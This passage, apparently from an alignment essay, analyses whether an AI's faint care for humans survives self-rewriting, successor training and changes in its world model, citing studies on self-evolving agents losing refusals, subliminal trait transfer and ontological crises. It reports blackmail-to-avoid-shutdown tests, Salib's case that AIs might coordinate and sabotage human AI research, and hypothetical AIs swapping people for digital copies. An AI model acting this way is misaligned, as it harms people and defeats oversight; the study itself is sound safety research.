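Only imperfect choice leads to losses that grow over time, and they can grow exponentially. At the first step, the agent counts a loss at step t as only γ^(t−1) times its size, so an agent that can overlook a loss of δ at the first step can overlook one of δ/γ^(t−1) at step t. Tětek and colleagues prove that an agent can actually lose about this much. Their example is a long series of policies, each of which appoints the next. The early policies act well, but from some distant point on, all of them act badly. The discounted loss at the first step is at most δ, so the agent may accept the whole series. The more steeply an agent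 discounts, the faster its losses can grow.

Agents with the other three faults never choose a successor they consider worse. They do the best they can with slightly inaccurate knowledge, and self-modification does not make it less accurate. If an agent has all four faults, the possible losses add up, but only the part due to imperfect choice grows.

The results look worse for K than for P. Suppose that each step's utility is U, with an ε of 10⁻⁹. K then contributes at most 10⁻⁷ to total future value. With a δ of 10⁻⁹, the possible loss from imperfect choice exceeds that amount after about 460 steps, some 2,000 steps before it could exceed P's contribution. If δ is above 10⁻⁷, the agent might lose K in its first rewrite. An error that never grows can also be enough to eliminate K. A utility function that is wrong by a billionth might lack K altogether, and the agent would then preserve that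 function perfectly.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will do this badly. Their model also leaves out people who might correct the agent. If an agent really cares less about the future, late losses are tiny by its own standards. But they matter if the designers added discounting only to make planning manageable, or if the AI will not decide what to do with Earth until step 500.

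The bound for imperfect choice also holds only on average over everything the agent might observe. The loss can be total after a sufficiently unlikely observation, however small δ is. A successor might therefore treat people well in every situation except a rare emergency, which could be the only time that K matters.

### What self-training has removed so far

The checking model does not specify how often an unchecked rewrite damages a value. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened to the safety of existing AI agents that retrain themselves or reorganize how they work.

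One coding agent, built on a model with 480 billion parameters, wrote itself notes on useful strategies from its past work. After three rounds, its refusal rate for harmful programming requests had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. The model's parameters had not changed, so its tendency to refuse was presumably still there, but the notes outweighed it. When the researchers told the model to treat the notes as references only, the rate rose to 66.9 per cent.

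In another experiment, an optimizer spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps that a coding agent followed, and judged each arrangement by how well the agent programmed. Refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. In the final arrangement, which looked harmless, the agent wrote three answers and picked one. It tended to pick the most detailed answer, which was often the most harmful one when the request was for malicious software.

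Shao and colleagues also tested models that set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. All of these models became less safe, although the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two they tracked over 200 training steps, safety declined gradually. A simulated customer service agent, by contrast, was stable for 50 rounds. It then received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. An AI that checked this agent at round 50 would have seen no sign of the coming decline.

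The refusal results show how quickly a behaviour can weaken when nothing in the process rewards it. Developers train models heavily to refuse harmful requests, so these results are not evidence that small values are lost first. In the checking model, v was zero for refusal, whatever its weight.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) found much more stability. The researchers gave each model one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. Each model then generated text, which they used to train a fresh copy of the original model, so only the text could pass the trait on. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With enough examples, a mystical, effusive tone lasted at least 20 generations. Smaller datasets gave erratic results. Superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but nearly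 vanished by the sixth generation when it had learned from 26. When the models trained on documents instead of conversations, a trait grew noticeably stronger in only 12 of 270 trials.

The main exception was training that started each round from the previous model and rewarded that model's answers over the original model's. This reliably strengthened some traits. It might strengthen a weak value, but it might also strengthen a competing one.

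The traits in this study showed up in a large share of the models' answers, whereas K might affect one answer in a million. A batch of 1,000 answers would then have only a 0.1 per cent chance of containing an example of K, and the next model would probably have nothing to learn it from. K might still be passed on without an example. Roe and colleagues cite earlier research in which models passed on beliefs through text that never mentioned them, though nobody has shown this for a value as weak as K.

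The method of retraining also matters a lot. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025) reports that retraining all the parameters of Llama3-8B on one narrow language task improved the model at that task, but cut its average score on four other tests from 0.62 to 0.14 and its programming score to zero. When researchers instead trained a small set of added parameters and left the originals alone, the average stayed at 0.62. Full retraining destroyed strong abilities along with weak ones, so an AI that used it carelessly might lose much of P too. The AI would be more likely to notice that loss, and could go back to the earlier copy.

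A behaviour can disappear well before the knowledge behind it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), small models learned an artificial grammar, then trained on text that never used some of its rules. They soon stopped using those rules in their own text, but lost the ability to interpret them only after much longer training. If values behave similarly, an AI that had recently lost K might still have most of what it needed to restore it. But an AI that checked only whether its successor understood what people need would miss the loss.

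Experiments in which a system watches for such changes are harder to interpret. *SAHOO* (2026) reports that a self-improving system with drift monitoring improved by about 13 per cent on average while staying aligned, but it only assumes that the same system would have drifted further without monitoring. Stroganov found that models which rewrote their own prompts without an assigned goal all settled on values that favoured other people's interests, and that they settled more often than models told to improve themselves. A prompt is short enough for a model to reread in full before each change, which makes it more like a single file of values than like a network's parameters. This may help explain why a core of shared values persisted from one version to the next.

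### Whether rare behaviours go first

The clearest evidence that rarely used contents are more fragile comes from research on how models retain facts. Wang and Bagci counted how often answers appeared in a large collection of training text and compared this with how well they survived damage to the models. The median correlation was 0.42 for capital cities and 0.38 for science questions. The capital's frequency mattered but the country's did not, so a model would tend to forget a rarely mentioned capital sooner even if the text often mentioned its country.

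Random damage to a model, such as noise in its parameters, made it fail short-answer tasks in nearly the same order as deliberate compression did. If values followed the same pattern, accidental damage would tend to remove the same values as deliberate compression.

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) offers a theory of why some behaviours would fail before others when quantization rounds off a model's parameters. Let m be the margin by which the model prefers one response to another, and σ the typical size of the disturbance from rounding, which doubles with each bit of precision removed. The chance that rounding reverses the preference is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of five times σ gives a chance of about one in 3.5 million, while a margin of half σ gives 31 per cent. Ferrara argues that behaviours which training seldom reinforces have narrow margins and so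 fail first. When two factory sites are equally good for P, the margin between them comes only from K's small contribution.

Ferrara adds that compression methods use sample text to decide which parameters to store most precisely, so they don't specifically protect a behaviour that the sample never calls for. An AI that compressed its successor using examples of paperclip production could damage K without triggering an error.

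The measurements support only part of this theory. Ferrara compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to about one, and it still refused about 98 per cent of directly harmful requests. This fits the idea that heavily reinforced behaviours survive, although the smaller models in Kadadekar's study often lost their refusals. Under the theory, avoiding stereotypes in open-ended answers should have been more fragile, because training seldom targets it directly. But an independent AI judge flagged stereotypes in 24 per cent of answers at about five bits and 27 per cent at about one, which Ferrara regards as roughly flat. A smaller judge from the same model family flagged far fewer answers, but the share rose more clearly, from 4 to 8 per cent. Ferrara treats the increase as provisional.

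A rare behaviour can also survive in a model without reaching its output. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), later stages of training can push models towards generic answers that leave out rare details. Common methods of generating text then discard the least likely words. For example, a method might keep only the most likely words that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, so a word at the bottom of the list with a 1 per cent chance would never appear. If K showed only in such words, a successor trained on the AI's text would have no examples of K, even though the AI still had it.

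A damaged model may be unable to detect what it has lost. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models kept giving fluent answers, and that their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. None of the warning signs they tested reliably predicted the loss across models without a set of known correct answers. An AI would therefore do well to record, before a rewrite, what it would choose in cases where only K matters, so that it can check afterwards whether K was damaged. A successor without K would have no reason of its own to make such a record.

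## Passing hard-to-specify values to a successor

An AI that edits its own code already has K and loses it only if an edit removes it. If the AI instead builds a system of a new design, it has to instill both P and K, because the new system starts with no values. It therefore faces the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) quotes a passage from the fictional forecast AI 2027 in which a system called Agent-4 wants to build Agent-5 and first has to solve "its own alignment problem".

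In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Salib (2024) argues that an AI can't pass on hard-to-specify values just by training its successor the way its developers trained it. He imagines an AI whose training rewarded it for making paperclips. It made them by bending metal, and came to value bending. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. It makes more paperclips than the first AI did, but the first AI regards this as a disaster because the successor uses metal that could have been bent.

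In goal misgeneralization, a system learns a goal that was correlated with reward in training instead of the goal that the reward measured. Salib cites an AI that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where chests always outnumbered keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

The AI's care for humans (K) is at even greater risk of being lost than the love of bending. If the AI acquired K by accident, the training reward did not specify it. A successor trained on an exact copy of that reward would care about humans only if the same accident happened again.

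The AI has at least four other ways to pass on its values. The comparison below and its calculations are illustrative and don't come from published work.

| Method | What the successor gets | Must the AI know it has K? | Must it be able to define K? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the old system whole | Every parameter | No | No |
| Writing the values out | A formal utility function | Yes | Yes |
| Training on judgments | A sample of the old AI's decisions | Only to choose the right cases | No |
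| Pointing to the old system | An instruction to value what the old AI valued | No | No |

### Copying the old system whole

An AI can copy all its parameters and run the copies on more or faster processors. Even a vague value survives this copying, but the copies only add numbers or speed and think no better than the original.

Salib sees risks even here. Large groups of agents, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that their members don't want. An AI may also have goals that refer to itself. If it wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, it doesn't value metal that a copy bends, so the two compete. K does better than P in this case, because if K is about how well humans fare, all the copies want the same thing for humans even while they fight over metal. The fight could still kill people if sparing them put a copy at a disadvantage.

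A successor with a new design can seldom use the old parameters unchanged, but its training can sometimes start from them. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tested whether small networks inherit their teachers' resistance to misleading patterns in data. Ordinary distillation did not reliably pass on this resistance, and many students relied on the misleading patterns more than their teachers did. Starting the student from the teacher's parameters helped, and so did choosing a teacher and student of similar size. The more an AI changes its successor's design, the less it can use either method.

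### Writing the values out

Here the AI lists its values, defines each in terms the successor can calculate, and installs the definitions as the successor's utility function. An AI that wants paperclips might manage this for P, but to define K, it has to decide what counts as a human, what it means for a human to do well, and how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Salib points out that a trained system's goals are spread across billions of parameters, so the AI would first have to interpret its own network.

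As with checking, the AI would put less work into defining K than into defining P. Suppose that each round of refinement halves what a definition misses and takes 10⁻¹¹ of the AI's resources. The AI would then refine its definition of P 36 times. With an ε of 10⁻⁹, it would refine its definition of K only six times, because a seventh round would gain less than it used up. That definition would still miss about 1.6 per cent of what K measures.

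The successor will look for the easiest way to satisfy the definition. If the definition covers health and long life but leaves out being awake, the easiest way may be to keep everyone unconscious. An error that was small in the cases the AI considered when writing the definition becomes almost total in the case the successor chooses. P has the same weakness, but the AI has a much stronger reason to find its gaps.

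### Training the successor on the old system's judgments

The AI can teach its values through examples instead of defining them. It works through many choices, records its decisions, and trains the successor to decide the same way. People pass on manners this way without being able to state the rules.

The successor can learn only what the examples contain. Suppose that K decides one choice in ten million, and that the AI trains its successor on a million randomly sampled judgments. The chance that at least one of them depends on K is

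1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

About nine times out of ten, the decisions are the same whether or not the AI has K. The AI would need about 30 million judgments for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one relevant case, and a billion to include a hundred on average. The successor might also learn nothing from a single case, since it could attribute the decision to some other difference between the options.

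The AI could pass on its exact score for each option as well as its decisions. The scores would then reflect K whenever an option affected people, even if K didn't change the decision. But K would change a score by at most one part in a billion, which the successor would probably treat as noise.

Targeted sampling works much better. The AI could write a thousand tests like those described earlier, in which only K affects the choice, instead of drawing a million random cases. But the AI has to know to look for K, and it has to choose cases from which the successor will generalize correctly. If the successor has only seen the old AI spare villages, for example, it might not spare people at sea.

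### Which lessons carry over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied which lessons a model extends to new situations. They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

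The most efficient training examples were much less similar to the test. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This set matched the best result from training on dilemmas like the test, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on it also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test had improved the test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere.

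Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the stories resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't fully understand why these methods work, and did most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models.

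An AI that wants to pass on K should therefore explain why it spares the village, and include cases unlike those it expects. But it can only do this if it knows its reasons, and Anthropic had the advantage of teaching values it had already described at length. Vivid stories about kindness might also make K much stronger in the successor than in the original AI. If K is satiable, the AI loses almost nothing from that error, because giving K more weight doesn't change how much people need.

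This research also shows that AI systems already help build new models. Claude drafted the advice examples, improved the users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote its answers to fit the constitution. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The researchers designed the procedure and chose the data. They have applied the lessons to every Claude model released since Claude Opus 4.5.

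### Traits that pass without being mentioned

K might also reach a successor through judgments that have nothing to do with people. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that models can pick up traits from data that contains no mention of them, and called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it loved cats and then had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything besides numbers and trained a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often chose cats.

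According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model or from models that behaved alike. Cloud's team also proved that if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, a small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move it further from the teacher's trait. This is encouraging for an AI that retrains a copy of itself, but the proof doesn't cover a successor with a new design, which starts from different parameters.

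Vo and colleagues trained three copies of a small model to prefer owls. Each copy produced numbers to train a fresh copy of the original model, which produced numbers to train the next, and so on through ten generations. The first models mentioned owls in every test answer. The rate fell to 55.6 per cent in the next generation and to 21.1 per cent by the tenth, while the untreated model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. When the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity still leaned towards them, and adding that pattern to an untreated model made it talk about owls. K might similarly survive inside a successor that never acts on it.

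Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. They found it only when they trained a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also mostly faded when the instructions changed. In one case, 50 per cent of a student's answers mentioned wolves when it was given the instructions it had trained with, but only 13 per cent did when it was given none, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model.

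Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* that some traits do transfer between model families. They told a Qwen model that it was GPT, then trained a Gemma model on output from the Qwen model that never mentioned the name. After 100,000 examples, the Gemma model ranked GPT as its most likely identity. Preferences for animals and plants also transferred between families, but more weakly and less predictably.

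Two of their other results are relevant to weak values. A student trained on a little data from a teacher that loved tigers tended to favour lions, and usually came to favour tigers only with more data. A faint care for humans might similarly be passed on as care for something similar to humans. When a teacher had two preferences, they competed, and the one its instructions mentioned second was weaker in the student until the researchers added more data. A faint care for humans would have to compete with P, which would be a far stronger competitor than a love of ferns.

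A student model can also acquire whole dispositions from its teacher while learning a skill. *Imprinting* (2026) reports that students became more cautious when they learned a task from a harm-avoiding teacher than when they learned it from a harm-accepting one. The effect appeared in all three students when the teachers came from one model family, but it was weaker and less consistent with teachers from another.

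In nearly all these experiments, the teacher's trait was strong and often dominated its answers. None shows that a value with a billionth of the weight would leave a usable trace in numbers or in judgments about factories. An AI building a system with a new design has the least reason to rely on such a trace.

### Pointing to the old system

The AI could instead tell its successor to value whatever the old AI valued. It would keep a complete copy of itself for the successor to study, and leave the more capable successor to find and define each value. K is then included even if the old AI never noticed it.

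The successor might be unsure whether the old AI held K. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the old AI cared about humans with a weight of 10⁻⁹. If it weights each possibility by its probability, K gets an expected weight of 10⁻¹⁰, still a hundred times what people need if their share is 10⁻¹². People would lose out only if the probability fell below about 0.1 per cent, or if the successor thought it nearly as likely that the old AI had wanted them to fare badly. But a successor that adopts only the most likely description of the old AI's values would drop K.

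An instruction to value what the old AI valued is hard to specify. The old AI had habits as well as values, and it often chose at random when the stakes were small. A successor would copy the old AI's mistakes if it treated every pattern in that behaviour as a value, but it would lose the weak values if it ignored faint patterns. The successor might also alter the stored copy of the old AI to make its values easier to satisfy, so the instruction has to refer to the old AI as it was on a particular date. Training could distort the instruction too, because a successor trained to value what the old AI valued might instead learn to do whatever the old AI would have approved of.

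A weak value K has one advantage when the AI passes on its values through an instruction instead of writing them out. If the same instruction also conveys the AI's main goal P, the AI has a very strong reason to get it right, and K benefits without any extra work. This happens only if P is also hard to define. An AI with a simple main goal can write P out in full and has little reason to bother with its other values.

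The AI also has to regard K as something it should pass on. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* describes a test in which five models chose three of five features to carry over to a second system. After training that told them they were their objective, they ranked the objective first 46 percentage points more often. After training that told them they were their preferences, they kept their preferences 26 points more often. An AI that identifies with its objective might therefore pass on P carefully and omit K.

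Some developers may not want an AI to pass on its own values. *Alignment Pretraining* includes a test question in which a model can make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. Choosing the developers' goals counts as the aligned answer, even if the model's own preferences are lost. People would lose nothing if the developers' goals included enough care for them.

### Salib's case that AIs would hold back

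If none of these methods is reliable, an AI might decide not to build a better successor. Salib argues that improved AIs threaten the AIs that build them in the same way that advanced AI threatens humans, and that an AI able to improve itself would probably see this.

Whether AIs would build more capable successors depends on the order in which they gain three abilities: improving AI, recognizing the risk from an improved system, and aligning that system with themselves. Salib expects them to recognize the risk first, then learn to improve AI, and solve alignment last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. In that case, AIs would stop improving at roughly human ability until they could align their successors, which would give people time to solve alignment first. If alignment were easier than improving AI, people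 would probably solve it soon.

The AIs would also have to stop one another from building more capable AI. Salib thinks they might manage this better than humans do, because there may be few of them at first, they could show each other their code, and identical copies could predict each other's choices. They might also sabotage human research into more capable AI.

Salib's argument is strongest for large changes made by training. It is weaker for an AI that only buys faster processors or installs an algorithm it can prove does the same job. Salib accepts that better hardware is less risky, but notes that it might require building a chip factory, which people could notice. Salib also notes that a much faster mind might still develop new goals.

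An AI could also improve in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that the AI's first successor need only be slightly more capable, so a method that worked on the AI might also work on the successor. truepath, a forum user who independently raised Salib's question, suspects that expanding one's own abilities is much easier than creating a new kind of mind. A commenter on the essay *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* adds that an AI could experiment with its own program and training process, and that the methods that produced it already suit systems like it. Small steps are less reassuring for K because each one is another chance to lose it.

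Competition is a further difficulty, because if 99 AIs refuse to build a successor and the hundredth is reckless or mistaken, the successor still gets built. Another commenter on the essay expects AIs to reason, as human developers do, that some other company's AI will go ahead anyway, and thinks selection will favour AIs that believe their alignment methods work. The essay concedes that developers could punish refusals or try again until a model complied.

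There is little direct evidence either way. A commenter describes a tabletop exercise in which people played AIs, and the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they doubted they could control the result. This shows that the argument for holding back can persuade people. Claude has worked on training data for later models, but developers assigned that work, so it doesn't settle the matter.

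### Whether a weak value could stop an upgrade

Salib's AI holds back from upgrading itself because it might lose its main goal. The risk of losing K alone is a much weaker reason to hold back. An AI with an ε of 10⁻⁹ would give up at most about a billionth of its resources to keep K, while an upgrade that raised its chance of achieving P from 90 to 91 per cent would be worth about ten million times as much to it as keeping K.

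K also adds little to the AI's other reasons for caution. If a method of transfer loses P one time in a million and K half the time, the expected losses are 10⁻⁶ for P and 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for K, so K accounts for only about a two-thousandth of the AI's reason to hesitate. The AI keeps K while it waits for a safe way to pass on P, but it stops waiting once it finds one, even if that method is not safe for K.

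K could still delay an upgrade. If a month's delay loses the AI 10⁻¹⁰, which fits Greenblatt's estimate, and the upgrade has a 50 per cent chance of losing K, the AI would wait up to five months for a method certain to preserve K. A capable AI might do a great deal of research in that time, but in a close race it would not wait at all.

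## Keeping a value about humans when the world model changes

An AI could copy K, its slight care for humans, word for word into every successor, and K could still end up applying to nothing. K measures how well humans fare, so the AI must identify which parts of the world are humans. It does so using its ontology, the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. An AI that keeps learning will probably replace its ontology, as physicists have replaced theirs, and the new one may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to a human.

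Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In his example, an AI that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms, in which case it can no longer work out how well it is meeting its goal.

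Simple goals have the same problem. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers an AI meant to make diamonds. Diamonds are made of carbon atoms, a carbon atom has six protons, and protons are made of quarks, which might be made of something still unknown. Even a programmer who knew exactly what diamonds are would have to find them in the AI's model of the world. So an AI's main goal, P, needs translating as well as K.

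Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent keeps its goals, but their proof does not settle how to translate those goals into a new world model. Their agent scores every future with its present utility function, but a function defined only on the old model's states is undefined on the new model's states. An AI could avoid this problem by valuing only its sensor readings, which it receives whatever model it uses. De Blanc rejected this because designers care about the world, and an AI that values a signal may manipulate it.

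### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the AI acts, the world moves to a new state, and the AI observes something. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A matrix A contains the probability of each observation in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 marks the new one. Both models have the same possible actions and observations.

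The utility function U₀ covers only the old states. De Blanc's solution is a map, φ, from each new state to the old states it most resembles. The map can divide a new state among several old ones, for example 70 per cent to one and 30 per cent to another. The utility of a new state j is then the average utility of the old states it maps to:

U₁(j) = Σᵢ φ(i,j)·U₀(i).

To find φ, the procedure also looks for a map in the other direction, which de Blanc called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. It chooses both maps so that each model can stand in for the other as well as possible:

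- φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ, and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ close to T₀ˣ, for every action x;
- A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

To compute φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, the AI translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts what action x would do there, and translates the result back. The result should match what the new model predicts directly. The conditions on A require a state and its translation to produce the same observations.

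De Blanc measured each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p·log(p/q), where p is the model's own prediction and q is the prediction made through the other model. The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree, and it grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. The best maps minimize the total divergence over all states and actions. The states' names don't matter, and if the two models have the same structure, φ should match each state to its counterpart.

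### A corridor that turns out to be longer

In de Blanc's test case, an AI believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. The table shows the best result of ten runs. The last column, which is not in the paper, uses the same map for an AI whose goal was to stand in the third of the four old cells.

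| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The AI still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But an AI that wanted to be in old cell 3 would now also be half satisfied in the middle of the corridor. The goal of standing at the right end translates cleanly because the AI can see when it is there. Old cells 2 and 3 look alike, so the program could tell them apart only by the effects of movement.

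The middle cell also shows how the procedure counts errors. Moving right from new cell 3 always takes the AI to cell 4. When the procedure predicts this move through the old model, it gives cell 4 a probability of only 36 per cent, with 50 per cent for cell 5 and 14 per cent for staying in cell 3. This adds −ln 0.36, or about 1, to the total mismatch. Some error always remains because a four-cell model cannot perfectly reproduce a five-cell corridor.

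De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for this kind of model and needs too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do if the AI's sensors or motors change, if the models use different time steps, or if their states vary continuously. The program also found several local optima, which are maps that no small adjustment improves. Two AIs with the same old goal and the same new model could therefore end up with different utility functions if their searches began in different places.

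Another limitation that matters for K is that the procedure scores a map only by how well it predicts and does not account for what the AI cares about. If an AI knows people mainly through written conversation, a digital copy that gives the same answers would count as an almost perfect match for a living person, even if that person would have regarded being copied and destroyed as death.

### What "humans" could come to mean

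After such a change, an AI might apply K to living bodies, to digital copies of people's brains, to humans it has edited, or to every animal with wants. The following example, which is not from published work, shows how a weak value could come to apply to the wrong group. It assumes that living people use 10⁻¹⁰ of the AI's resources and digital copies use 10⁻¹², roughly in line with Greenblatt's estimates. The other numbers are invented. The second column gives the value of K that the translation assigns to each option, and the last two columns give the AI's net gain, which is ε times K minus the resources used.

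| What the AI keeps | K | Share of resources | Net gain if ε = 10⁻⁹ | Net gain if ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.00 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.999 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Edited people who need less | 0.98 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.30 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.80 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Digital copies | 0.95 | 10⁻¹² | 9.49 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI keeps living people if the weight is one millionth, but at one billionth it replaces them with digital copies, even though it has enough resources to keep them alive and the copies score slightly lower under its own translation. The replacement loses 5 per cent of K, worth 5 × 10⁻¹¹, and saves about twice that for P. At this weight, the AI would accept any substitute that took almost no resources and scored above about 0.9. If two options scored the same, it would choose the one that used fewer resources, however small the difference.

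So the AI can keep K in name while interpreting it in whatever way leaves the most for P. K has little effect on how the AI interprets P. The AI may also be unsure what counts as a paperclip, but it gives K a weight of only a billionth, so it would not accept a noticeably worse version of paperclips for the sake of K.

The AI could avoid choosing by dividing K's weight among the candidates. With three candidates, each would get a third of a billionth, more than any of them needs, so people would survive in all three forms. But with more than ten equally weighted candidates, living people would get less than the 10⁻¹⁰ they need. If the AI instead counted every creature equally, people would be a tiny part of K compared with nematodes, the microscopic worms that are the most numerous animals.

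### The exchange on "pseudokindness"

Soares, Christiano and Habryka argued about this problem in 2023, in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Christiano had defined kindness as respect for the preferences of whatever weak agents exist. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the ordinary word had too many associations. He objected that respecting preferences could mean many things. For instance, an AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would wish for things that left them alive and well. If the AI tried to satisfy a baby's preferences, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up.

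Soares also doubted that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could instead spend the money helping the fish develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An agent can leave a preference unsatisfied even when satisfying it would take very few resources, if a slightly different use of those resources suits its other values better.

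Habryka suspected that "existing", "weak", "agent" and "preferences" would all turn out to be confused ideas once a mind understood the world better. He imagined someone from a pre-modern society who is surprised that later people do nothing for the gods in the sky or for the spirits that make plants grow. Those later people had stopped believing in gods and spirits, without ever deciding to treat them harshly. Similarly, an AI that cares about humans might come to care about some idealized human instead. For a language model, he speculated, that might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text.

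Christiano replied that a helper can ask. Most people who tried to help some creatures would try something else if the creatures strongly disliked it. He thought some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but that they were unusual. Trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy too, so a helper can avoid killing people without having a perfect theory of what they want. Another participant added that a helper afraid of doing harm can leave the others alone.

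This reply works well against the kind of substitution in the table. Suppose K includes asking people, so that any option they reject scores zero. Replacing them with digital copies against their will would then lose the AI the full 10⁻⁹ and save it only 10⁻¹⁰, so it would keep them alive. Asking works because P can gain at most the resources people would have used from a substitute, and those are worth less to the AI than K.

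Soares answered that people might never object. Their preferences are not very consistent, so they might agree to each of many small steps and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. He compared this to teenagers with foolish philosophies who would commit to them permanently if they had the power. An AI that gained from the final result could choose the steps. Christiano thought this set the standard too high, because the question was only whether the help would be as bad as death.

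Asking also assumes that the AI still sees people as the ones to ask, which Habryka doubted. One commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would refuse a process of reflection that it expected to end horribly. Habryka answered that the process would not seem horrible to the AI. He is deeply horrified by the reflection that led some people to their ethical views, although it did not feel horrifying to them. The commenter's argument protects K against changes that look bad by the AI's present standards, but if the AI's ontology changes, it may be unclear what those standards imply.

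Soares conceded that an AI might keep people and warp them. He could also imagine many kinds of mind coming to grant weak creatures' wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that they would do right by those creatures in the way a reasonable person would. Christiano thought the difference between keeping bodies and storing minds mattered if an AI would give up only a trillionth of its resources, but not if it would give up a billionth, because then nobody had to die.

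### Distortion by stronger values

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways an AI might understand "free people getting what they want", which they offer as illustrations, not predictions. It might grant any wish within an energy budget, until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might fulfil people's wishes for revenge along with their kinder ones, or govern them forever by the values of the 2020s. It might put everyone's digitized brains in a simulation and leave them alone, letting the first person to master the system become a permanent dictator.

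Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish an AI that has part of what humans value from one that has all of it at a low weight. An AI that valued everything people value except novelty might repeat one perfect day forever. K in the formula measures how well people really fare, so it is a complete value, though its weight is low. Yudkowsky and Soares think training is unlikely to produce such a value, but their point about distortion applies even to a correct K.

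For example, suppose an AI has a correct K with a weight of 10⁻⁹ and also wants people to be predictable, with a weight of 10⁻⁷. It can edit people to be completely predictable, but this would make their lives 30 per cent worse. The AI would gain 10⁻⁷ and lose 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it would edit them. People's objections would not stop it, because even if K fell to zero, the AI would lose only a hundredth of what it gained. It would still set aside resources for people afterwards, because it would still care about them.

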